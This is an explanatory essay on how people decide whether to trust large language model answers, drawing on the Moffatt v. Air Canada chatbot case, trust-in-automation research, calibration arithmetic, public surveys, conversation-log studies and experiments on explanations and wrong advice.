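# How people judge whether to trust a large language model, and how far they can check it

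## What has to be judged when someone relies on a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how it is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, as do many customer-service assistants and search tools. Their answers tend to be fluent whether or not they are right, and users seldom see where an answer came from, so they have to decide which answers to act on. Psychologists and engineers studied the same kind of decision about autopilots and factory controls long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for discussing trust in LLMs comes from their work.

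A model's *developer* is the company or group that trains and releases it. An *operator* builds a service on the model and is publicly responsible for it. The *user* reads the model's answers and acts on them, usually without expert knowledge of models.

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto the same day, applied for the refund within a week, and later learned from staff that the airline did not give these refunds after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages, interest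 and fees. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and it may not have been a language model. This section supposes that it was, as a similar service very likely would be today.

Three questions about the reply are easy to confuse: whether it was true, whether the airline's own documents supported it, and whether the chatbot was dependable for questions of that kind. The reply was false, because the airline's policy allowed no late applications. The page on the airline's site linked from the words "bereavement fares" in the reply did not support it either, because the policy there excluded requests after travel. A single exchange cannot settle whether the chatbot was dependable, because it does not show how often the chatbot answered similar questions correctly.

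A claim can also be supported by a source and still be false, or be true without any support. For example, a shop might extend its refund period from 30 days to 60 while its refund page still lists 30. A model's answer of "30 days" would then be supported by the page but false, while an answer of "60 days" produced without any document would be true by luck. *Groundedness* means that the source a claim rests on supports it. *Reliability* is how often a model's output is right on a stated kind of task. The kind of task has to be stated because a chatbot may do well on baggage allowances and badly on refunds. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

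Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal still found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. The ruling settles who pays for the error, but it doesn't help the next customer spot a wrong answer.

### How the answer comes about

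Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well. The parameters make some continuations more likely than others, but they are not a searchable record of the training text. A model can produce a plausible refund period for an airline even if its training text contained nothing about that airline's refunds, because sentences about refunds usually include a number of days.

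Further training, or post-training, shapes how the model behaves in conversation. People write sample answers or rank several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the parameters towards the preferred ones. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, these workers' judgements define the "human preferences" that guide a model, while clients and managers often choose which values count. Post-training can make a model more accurate as well as more agreeable. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, reports that improvements in ability increasingly come from this stage. Post-training also gives customer-service answers their courteous and assured manner, even when the content is wrong.

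Developers try to give a model a certain character through this training, but they cannot be sure of succeeding. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, is central to their training. Anthropic warns in the preface that a model's behaviour may still depart from it.

The operator then adds a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally does not see. An airline's prompt might limit the model to travel questions and ask for short replies. Developers also write system prompts for their own chat products. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes their contents as dry and fairly straightforward, citing a rule in the Claude Opus 4.5 prompt about leaving out bullet points on request. Anthropic publishes these prompts, while other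 laboratories, according to Lawfare, keep theirs private. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Claude's new constitution* that the constitution used in training is more than ten times as long as the published Opus 4.5 system prompt, and that a user had extracted an earlier version of it from the model even though it was not in the prompt.

Instructions from different parties can conflict, so developers train models to prioritize some instructions over others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls its ranking the Chain of Command. In the same document, OpenAI promises never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover an airline that pays to use the model and writes its own system messages.

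Many services add a search step, in which software finds passages in the operator's documents that resemble the question and gives them to the model with the question. This allows the answer to be grounded in those documents, but the process can still fail. The search may return the page on cancelled flights instead of the page on bereavement, or last year's version of the right page. Even when the search returns the right passage, the model may write something that departs from it.

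The last factor is sampling. The model computes a probability for every candidate for the next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "within" the candidates are "90" with probability 0.6, "30" with 0.3 and various others with 0.1. Three in ten customers who ask the same question will then get a 30-day deadline, in a sentence as smooth as the one the others get. Operators can often reduce this randomness through a setting. If they remove it entirely, every customer gets "90", which helps only if that is the correct deadline.

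Each party sees a different part of all this. The user sees the question, the answer and perhaps a link. Some models also write a *reasoning trace*, a stretch of text before the final answer, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of it, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. The operator sees its own prompt and documents and can keep a record of which passages the search returned and what customers received. It usually knows little about the training. The developer knows the training data and methods and can inspect every parameter, yet it may never see the airline's current fare rules, and no general technique lets it read off from the parameters why one particular answer came out. Nobody in the chain has the whole picture, and the person with the smallest share of it is often the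 one who bears the cost of an error. (The picture also ages, since developers and operators change their systems over time.)

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the standard account of how people come to depend on machines they cannot fully understand. It defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is behaviour, which here means acting on the output. Moffatt's belief that the 90-day rule would hold was trust, and buying the ticket was reliance.

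Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition. They distinguish trust from behaviour because workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, and a study that infers trust directly from behaviour will attribute their effects to trust. A customer with no time to wait on the telephone may act on a chatbot's answer while doubting it. Another may trust the chatbot but ring anyway because the fare is high.

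Trusting a system more than its abilities justify is called overtrust, and trusting it less is called distrust. Both can do harm, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

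Lee and See ask that trust have *resolution* and *specificity* as well as match a system's general capability. Resolution means that trust rises and falls noticeably as capability does. Someone who trusts every chatbot answer to the same moderate degree may have the right level of trust on average but no resolution. Specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole.

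People can base trust on a system's *performance* (what it has done so far), its *process* (how it works) or its *purpose* (why its designers built it and for what use). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. The airline's customer has very little information about any of the three. They may have seen no earlier answers, can't see how the system works, and have to infer its purpose from the company's logo.

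Lee and See wrote about autopilots and plant controllers. Eva Parashou objects that their definition misses much of the relation between a person and a language model, where the user's beliefs and experience matter as much as the system's design and both keep changing. This objection is more about what produces trust than what trust is, and Lee and See's model already includes a feedback loop and the influence of culture, organisation and gossip.

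A later review, also called *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), sorts those influences into three layers, based on 127 experiments from 101 papers. *Dispositional* trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. *Situational* trust depends on the circumstances and the person's state at the time. *Learned* trust comes from knowledge of the system, some of it held before first use and some gained during use. In Moffatt's case, the layers might have been a general readiness to believe computers, the pressure of booking a flight on the day of a death, and an existing opinion of Air Canada.

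The layers are harder to separate in practice. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) complain in *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers use "situational" and "learned" interchangeably, which is understandable because learned trust grows out of a series of situations. They prefer a simpler division between the expectations a person has before using a system and how the person adjusts them afterwards. They give the example of a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control for the first time, over ten drives in two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The drivers forgot limitations that they had read about in the manual but never encountered on the road.

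Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, used Hoff and Bashir's scheme to study trust among 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. The students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising and had little trust in it for producing citations, which is some evidence of specificity. More frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, but because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether use increased trust or trust led to more use.

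### Accepting the right answers

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and three people each decide which to accept. Person A accepts everything. Person B accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Person C accepts 80 answers at random, which on average include 64 right and 16 wrong.

Palod and colleagues define the *false trust rate* as the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts as correct. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong answers, and *underreliance* is rejecting right ones.

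| Person | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust rate | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 20% | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| B | 70 | 10 | 12.5% | 10 of 20 | 10 of 80 |
| C | 64 | 16 | 20% | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 |

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. B and C each accept 80 answers from a model that is right 80 times in 100, so both look well calibrated. Only B shows *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. B accepts 87.5% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. C accepts 80% of both and A accepts 100% of both, so neither has a gap. A model's stated confidence can also be calibrated without discriminating. A model that attached "80% sure" to all 100 answers would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure wouldn't help anyone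 pick out the 20 wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues acknowledge that people can lower the false trust rate by rejecting nearly every answer. Someone who accepts a single correct answer and nothing else scores 0%, but rejects the other 79 correct answers. The researchers therefore also report recall, the share of correct answers that a person accepts. Recall is 100% for A, 87.5% for B and 80% for C.

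A and B each make 80 correct judgements. A is right to accept 80 answers, and B is right to accept 70 and reject 10. Which of them does better depends on how much is lost through each kind of error. Let *w* be the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *r* the loss from rejecting a right one. A then loses 20*w*, B loses 10*w* + 10*r*, and a person who rejects everything loses 80*r*. B loses less than A when *w* is greater than *r*, and less than the person who rejects everything when *w* is less than 7*r*. C loses 16*w* + 16*r*, and so never does better than both A and the person who rejects everything. For Moffatt, a needless call about the deadline would have taken some minutes, while the wrong answer cost about $650. That loss is far more than seven times the other, so even B's skill would not justify accepting an answer unchecked. Moffatt did telephone the airline that day to ask how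 large the discount was, but there is no evidence that late applications came up.

Counting errors answer by answer can mislead researchers about their cause. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a contradiction in earlier experiments. People working with an AI system often did worse than the system alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet most of their losses came from accepting its wrong recommendations, which looks like relying on it too much. To resolve this, the researchers define the reliance level as the share of cases in which a person follows the system, counting only cases where the person's own answer differed from the system's. Overreliance then means a level above that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information.

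Guo and colleagues then split the loss into two parts. The loss from relying too much or too little is *R* − *M*, where *R* is the ideal decision-maker's expected score and *M* is the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level. The loss from following the system in the wrong cases is *M* − *P*, where *P* is the score the person gets. They divide both losses by the ideal decision-maker's gain over always following the better of the two, person or system. If B and C face the same cases and follow the system equally often, their reliance loss is the same, and C's extra loss comes entirely from following the system in the wrong cases. Telling C to be more sceptical or more trusting would not reduce that extra loss.

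The scheme only works for someone who already had their own answer, and a customer asking about an unfamiliar refund rule has none. Its benchmark still applies, though, and its ideal decision-maker uses only the signs available. If right and wrong answers look exactly alike to the user, the best the user can do is accept everything, as A does, or reject everything. The user can't match B's result until something distinguishes the wrong answers from the right ones.

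## How much people say they trust language models, and how often they check them

Users who can't tell that an answer is wrong by reading it can still check it or decide not to act on it. What they do depends partly on how much they already trust the model. In many surveys, people have reported how much they trust language models, and in a few, how often they check the answers. The results differ so much that the percentages mean little without the questions people were asked.

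### Stated trust

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports on an online survey of 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Participants rated how much they trusted six sources of information, including AI chatbots, experts and search engines, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Each person rated the sources on two of six topics, which gave roughly 640 ratings per topic.

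| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

Experts, online search, and friends and family ranked above chatbots on most topics. Newspapers and television ranked below them, and social media lower still. On climate change, chatbots also ranked above friends and family. Americans similarly regard health care providers as more accurate than any other source of health information, according to *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026).

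The British participants belonged to Prolific, a website where people volunteer for paid studies, and 92.7% of them had used a language model. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute put the figure for the UK public at 40%, and a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC put it at 58%. Enock and Margetts warn that their figures for use probably don't represent the country. The same must apply to some degree to their figures for trust, because use predicted trust more strongly than age, gender, education or politics did. Depending on the topic, people who used a chatbot at least weekly had between 3.27 and 4.54 times the odds of trusting one that other participants had. (The odds are the number of people who trust divided by the number who don't.)

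A rough calculation for legal matters shows how much the panel's frequent chatbot use could raise its trust figures. About 68% of the panel used a chatbot at least weekly, and 69% of the whole panel trusted chatbots on legal matters. With an odds ratio of 4.54 between regular users and everyone else, these figures imply that about 80% of regular users trusted chatbots on legal matters, against about 46% of the others. Ipsos found that only 35% of people were weekly users. With that share, overall trust would fall to about 58%, assuming that people on the panel resemble people outside it who use chatbots equally often.

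As with the Edinburgh students, the link between use and trust doesn't show which causes the other. A general liking for new technology may cause both.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots. Among those who didn't, 45% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason and another 30% gave it as a minor one. Distrust seems to keep some people from using chatbots, although more non-users gave lack of interest (60%) or worries about personal data (54%) as a major reason.

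Surveys give mixed evidence on whether trust in AI has grown as more people use it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, while trust in AI-generated information hardly changed. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run with the Associated Press, found that confidence had improved since 2024. Neither trend shows whether using AI builds trust. The newest users may be the most doubtful, which could hold down the average even if each person's trust grew with use.

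The American figures also look much lower than the British ones. Only 21% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI was reliable and factual, and 49% were not very or not at all confident. But the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) suggests that the British may be less trusting than Americans. Across the six countries it surveyed, an average of 29% of people said they trusted ChatGPT. The UK was the exception, with more people distrusting ChatGPT than trusting it.

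Much of the disagreement comes from how each survey classifies people in the middle. Enock and Margetts count "somewhat" as trust. Quinnipiac's nearest option is "only some of the time", and its summary groups that answer with "hardly ever". Someone with moderate trust can therefore count as trusting in one survey and distrustful in the other. AP-NORC's figures leave about 42% of people between its two groups, so a headline that counted everyone who was at least somewhat confident could have said "about half" instead of "9%". The Reuters Institute also asked about named products, and most products other than ChatGPT scored under 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them.

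Reporting moderate trust may be sensible, since a model that is right on some questions and wrong on others deserves to be trusted "only some of the time". But it doesn't show which of the model's answers the person would accept. All three people in the earlier example, including the one who accepted everything and the one who accepted answers at random, could truthfully have said that they trusted the model somewhat. The British ratings do show some variation by topic, with people trusting chatbots much less on relationships than on the other topics. But the figures for the five public topics are within eight percentage points of each other.

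### Claims about checking

Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) reports that 90% of Americans who use AI tools for medical information take steps to check it. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,057 adults in February and March 2026, of whom 1,285 used AI tools this way. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through Prolific and found much less checking. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 12 had cross-checked it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that a UK survey for the Association of Online Publishers found that 26% of ChatGPT users would click on at least one media link in an answer.

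Sampling error can't explain this spread. A result of 12 out of 63 people is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 30%, which is far below 90%.

The wording of the questions explains more of the difference between surveys. Merck Manuals' figure counts anyone who takes any step to check an answer, however rarely. Far fewer people took each of the most common steps: 41% talked to a health professional, 39% compared the answer with other websites or AI tools, 37% checked the sources in the answer, and 32% used academic or medical databases. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that in another American survey, by Rock Health, 81% of people who asked AI about their health then took some relevant action. Of these, 42% searched further to verify the answer and 40% consulted a health care provider, or about a third of all users in each case. The surveys agree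 much better about particular steps than about checking in general.

The publishers' figure measures what people say they would do, and only for links to media sites, so it would not count a user who opened a government page or rang a doctor. People also follow links out of interest, so a click isn't always a check. The Brussels Times nevertheless reported the result as the share of users who click on links "to verify the information". Surveys that ask about clicking in other ways get higher numbers. In the Reuters Institute's six countries, a third of people said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers to the sources, while 28% said they rarely or never did. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites a 2026 report in which 42% of chatbot users always or often click through to the original news sources.

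Stakes probably matter too. People have more reason to check health answers than answers in general, because a mistake about health can do more harm. This could explain part of the gap between Merck Manuals and the publishers, but Yun and Bickmore also asked about health. Their participants were less likely to follow advice from chatbots than from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, and also less likely to cross-check it. Someone who doesn't intend to act on an answer has little need to check it, so a low rate of checking can reflect caution. Even so, 30 of the 63 followed the advice. At most 12 of those 30 cross-checked, so at least 18 followed advice without doing so.

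Checking is also harder for some people than for others. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health. Twenty-two percent of adults said they did so because chatbots are cheap or free, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. These people may be hoping to avoid or postpone talking to a professional, which was the most popular check in the Merck Manuals survey. Nearly all the people who used chatbots for health called the information at least somewhat helpful, but a wrong answer can seem helpful until someone acts on it.

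The results of both surveys also suit their sponsors. Merck Manuals publishes medical reference works and presents them, along with its own AI search tool, as a way to check other AI tools' answers, so it benefits from a survey in which nearly everyone uses AI cautiously and wants something to check it against. The Association of Online Publishers represents companies that lose visitors when people stop at a chatbot's answer, so a low figure for clicking links helps its case. Established polling firms did the fieldwork for both surveys, and nothing suggests that either figure is false. But a sponsor can decide what counts as checking and which number goes in the headline. Merck Manuals accepted a second AI tool as a check, and the publishers' association counted only links to sites like its members' own.

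Some people may never check because they don't know that AI tools can make up information or sources. Reeves (2026), in the companion article *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports that 37% of the 1,000 people in the publishers' survey did not realise this. In the US, only 20% of AP-NORC's respondents thought it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

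Surveys about checking count the people who say they check a chatbot's answers, but the risk to a user depends on how many answers go unchecked. If ten people each receive twenty answers and each check one, all ten can truthfully say they check what a chatbot tells them, even though 95% of the answers went unchecked. Estimating the share of unchecked answers requires records of actual conversations.

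### Checking inside the conversation

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, drawn from 98,007 conversations in two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that users of several chatbots shared publicly, and the researchers used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to contribute. The most recent conversations date from October 2025, so the study doesn't cover how people treat newer models.

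The researchers first set aside pairs in which the answer contained nothing checkable or the reply did not engage with it. They sorted the remaining replies into three groups, illustrated here with the airline chatbot's false 90-day rule. *Checking* means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation without offering a different answer, as when a customer replies "Where does it say that?" or "Are you sure?" *Challenging* means disputing the answer or proposing another, whether or not the correction is right, as when a customer replies "Your website says I have to apply before I fly." *Accepting* means moving on with no visible doubt, as when a customer asks where to send the form. A reply that both asks for a source and offers a correction counts as challenging. Checking and challenging together make up *scrutiny*.

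A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sorted the pairs. One person then reviewed 650 of them without seeing the model's labels and agreed with 81% of the accepting labels, 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels. This review did not measure how many checks or challenges the model missed, and no second person coded the same pairs, so the overall rate is less exact than readers might expect from the size of the collection.

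Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 qualifying replies. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. People may be especially likely to share conversations in which they caught a chatbot's mistake, which would raise ShareChat's rate, but the two collections also differ in their users and models.

Scrutiny clustered in certain conversations. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, the top tenth had scrutiny rates of about 71% or more. Some of this is chance, because even if every conversation had the same average rate, about one in seven of those with exactly five exchanges would contain three or more checks or challenges. The researchers estimate that differences between conversations account for about a fifth of the variation in scrutiny, which is a better measure of the clustering.

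Scrutiny varied with the subject of the conversation. Of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 14.0% were in the most heavily scrutinised tenth, compared with 12.4% of those that began with a search for information and 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it, so the user finds the error without looking for it. A draft letter can't be tested this way, and much of it is a matter of taste.

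After challenging an answer, users challenged the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after an accepting reply, a difference of about 24.6 percentage points. To test whether one challenge prompted another, Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of the replies within each conversation. A difference of 18.3 points remained, so most of the repetition arose because some conversations had many challenges throughout. The pattern was the same for checking, with a difference of 13.6 points before shuffling and 10.8 after. It is unclear from the data whether those conversations differed because of a sceptical user, a difficult subject or a poor run of answers.

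Biswas and Lin also recorded what the answers gave users to check. Phrases that invoke an outside authority, such as "research suggests", appeared in 31.9% of qualifying answers, while a written web address appeared in 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high. A reviewer who looked at about 20 of the flagged answers agreed that roughly two-thirds invoked an authority, which would reduce the share to about 21%, still some 16 times the share with a web address. The second figure may understate what users saw, because the collections don't preserve everything that appeared on screen. ChatGPT and Gemini conversations, for instance, lack the separate source fields that Perplexity and Grok conversations keep. Even allowing for this, a user who wants to check a claim that "research suggests" something must often find the research first. (A link makes that easier, but whether the linked page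 supports the claim is a separate question.)

Users were more likely to check or challenge an answer, rather than accept it, when it contained a link. After adjusting for the platform, the subject and the length of the answer, the ratio of checks to acceptances was about 1.7 times as high for answers with a web address as for answers without one, and the ratio of challenges to acceptances was about 1.9 times as high. Users may have opened the links and found problems, or links may have been more common on disputed subjects. Users also checked slightly more often when an answer expressed uncertainty. The wording and links in an answer predicted the reply poorly, scoring 0.551 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The opening request and the stage of the conversation predicted it a little better, at 0.592. Experiments that change one feature of an answer at a time are better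 suited to showing what makes people accept it.

The logs do not record clicks on sources, searches in another window or phone calls, so a customer who calls the airline, confirms the refund rule and returns to ask for the form counts as accepting the answer. Answers that received no reply are also missing, including the final answer of many conversations, which may well be the one the user acted on. The true share of answers that people check could therefore be well above 28.7%, or below it if people tend to leave without replying once they have what they came for.

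Scrutinizing an answer doesn't mean that the check worked. If a customer is given a false rule, asks "Are you sure?" and gets the same rule again, the exchange still counts as scrutiny in the log. Biswas and Lin did not test whether the answers were right, so their results can't be converted into rates of overreliance or underreliance. For example, if three answers in ten are wrong, a user who questions only those three has the same scrutiny rate as a user who questions three correct ones.

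## Judging an answer by how it is written

Most users' replies in the conversation logs showed no doubt, and some of those users must have judged the answer just by reading it. Readers who know the subject can compare an answer with what they know. A pharmacist, for example, would notice a starting dose five times too high. Readers without that knowledge can still notice how long the answer is, how smoothly it reads, how specific its details are, and how friendly or confident it sounds.

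### Why good writing is weak evidence

When a person writes with detail and confidence, it is often a sign that they know the subject. Someone who has never read an airline's refund policy would struggle to write three detailed paragraphs about it, and would probably hesitate or stay vague. But a language model produces three paragraphs as easily as one sentence, and its training favours a confident tone on every subject. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, gave Moffatt an exact deadline for a refund that the airline did not offer.

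A feature of the writing is a sign that an answer is right only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right. If 90% of both the right and the wrong answers sound confident, that makes 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so a confident answer has an 80% chance of being right, the same as any other answer. If only 9 of the 20 wrong answers sounded confident, the chance would rise to 72 in 81, or about 89%. The same arithmetic applies to length, detail and tone.

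In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 young adults who used language models daily to think aloud while reading long texts by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and to mark anything that seemed doubtful. The texts covered topics that most people recognise but don't know in detail. Both very specific details and vague passages made the readers suspicious. Readers who knew something about a topic noticed conflicts with what they knew, while those who knew nothing about it tended to doubt the text in general rather than particular claims.

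Readers also looked for contradictions within a text, but this check can mislead them too. One reader asked why a text gave 1968 as the date of first detection when an earlier sentence mentioned an observation in 1054. If the text was about the Crab Nebula, as the dates suggest, both dates could be right. Astronomers saw the star explode in 1054, and in 1968 they detected the pulsar it left behind.

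### The model's confidence and the reader's

A model's internal probabilities can separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than its readers can. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference with 301 participants in the US. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. These models date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions.

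For a multiple-choice question, the researchers read off the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and scaled them to add up to one. They took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. For a trivia question, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants did not see these numbers. They read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Each participant judged 40 answers.

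The researchers compared both kinds of confidence with the truth. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in the band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a reader gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 36 of them (60%) are right. The reader gives another 40 answers a 50% chance, and 20 of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The researchers measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

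| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

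Readers given ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how many answers were right. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging answers on it.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated readers' overconfidence. To cover every level of model confidence, the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. But this can't be the main explanation, because readers were worst calibrated on PaLM 2, whose accuracy was almost the same on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%). It also doesn't explain why readers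 were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' own probabilities distinguished them much better on the same questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to vary the length of their explanations and the confidence they expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions, with a median of nine words across the models, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average score for telling them apart, called discrimination, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

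The wording also had a strong effect, even though the models were told how to word their answers. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. Depending on the instruction, it wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of this answer, and gave reasons each time.

To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the table shows, and readers' confidence now differed more between right and wrong answers.

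Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that matched its wording in this way, and the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, they also reported averages over all the cut-offs they tried. These were 0.649 for discrimination and 0.203 for calibration error, still better than with ordinary explanations but by a smaller margin.

Participants' own answers did not improve when they became better at judging the model's answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who know that an answer is doubtful don't necessarily know the right one, although they can better judge when to look it up.

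The researchers suggest two reasons why ordinary explanations sound more certain than the model's probabilities warrant. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may favour convincing ones. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. The experiments tested neither idea.

### Following wrong advice

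A confidence rating doesn't commit a participant to anything. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people would adopt a chatbot's wrong answers as their own. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Participants answered seven puzzles of a kind that tempts people into a particular mistake. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

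Participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not.

| First experiment | Puzzles answered correctly | Advice followed when consulted |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | – |
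| Chatbot gave right answers | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot gave wrong answers | 31.5% | 79.8% |

Accuracy was therefore about 25 percentage points higher with right advice available and about 14 points lower with wrong advice. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which participants never consulted the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed right advice only 12.9 points more often than wrong advice. For Person B in the earlier example, the difference was 37.5 points.

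Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. But following wrong advice doesn't prove that someone failed to scrutinise it. Some participants may have read the rationale carefully and found it convincing. Others would have given the same answer alone, since the planted answers were common mistakes and participants without the chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the chatbot's influence than the 80% follow rate, because it is measured against people who didn't have the chatbot.

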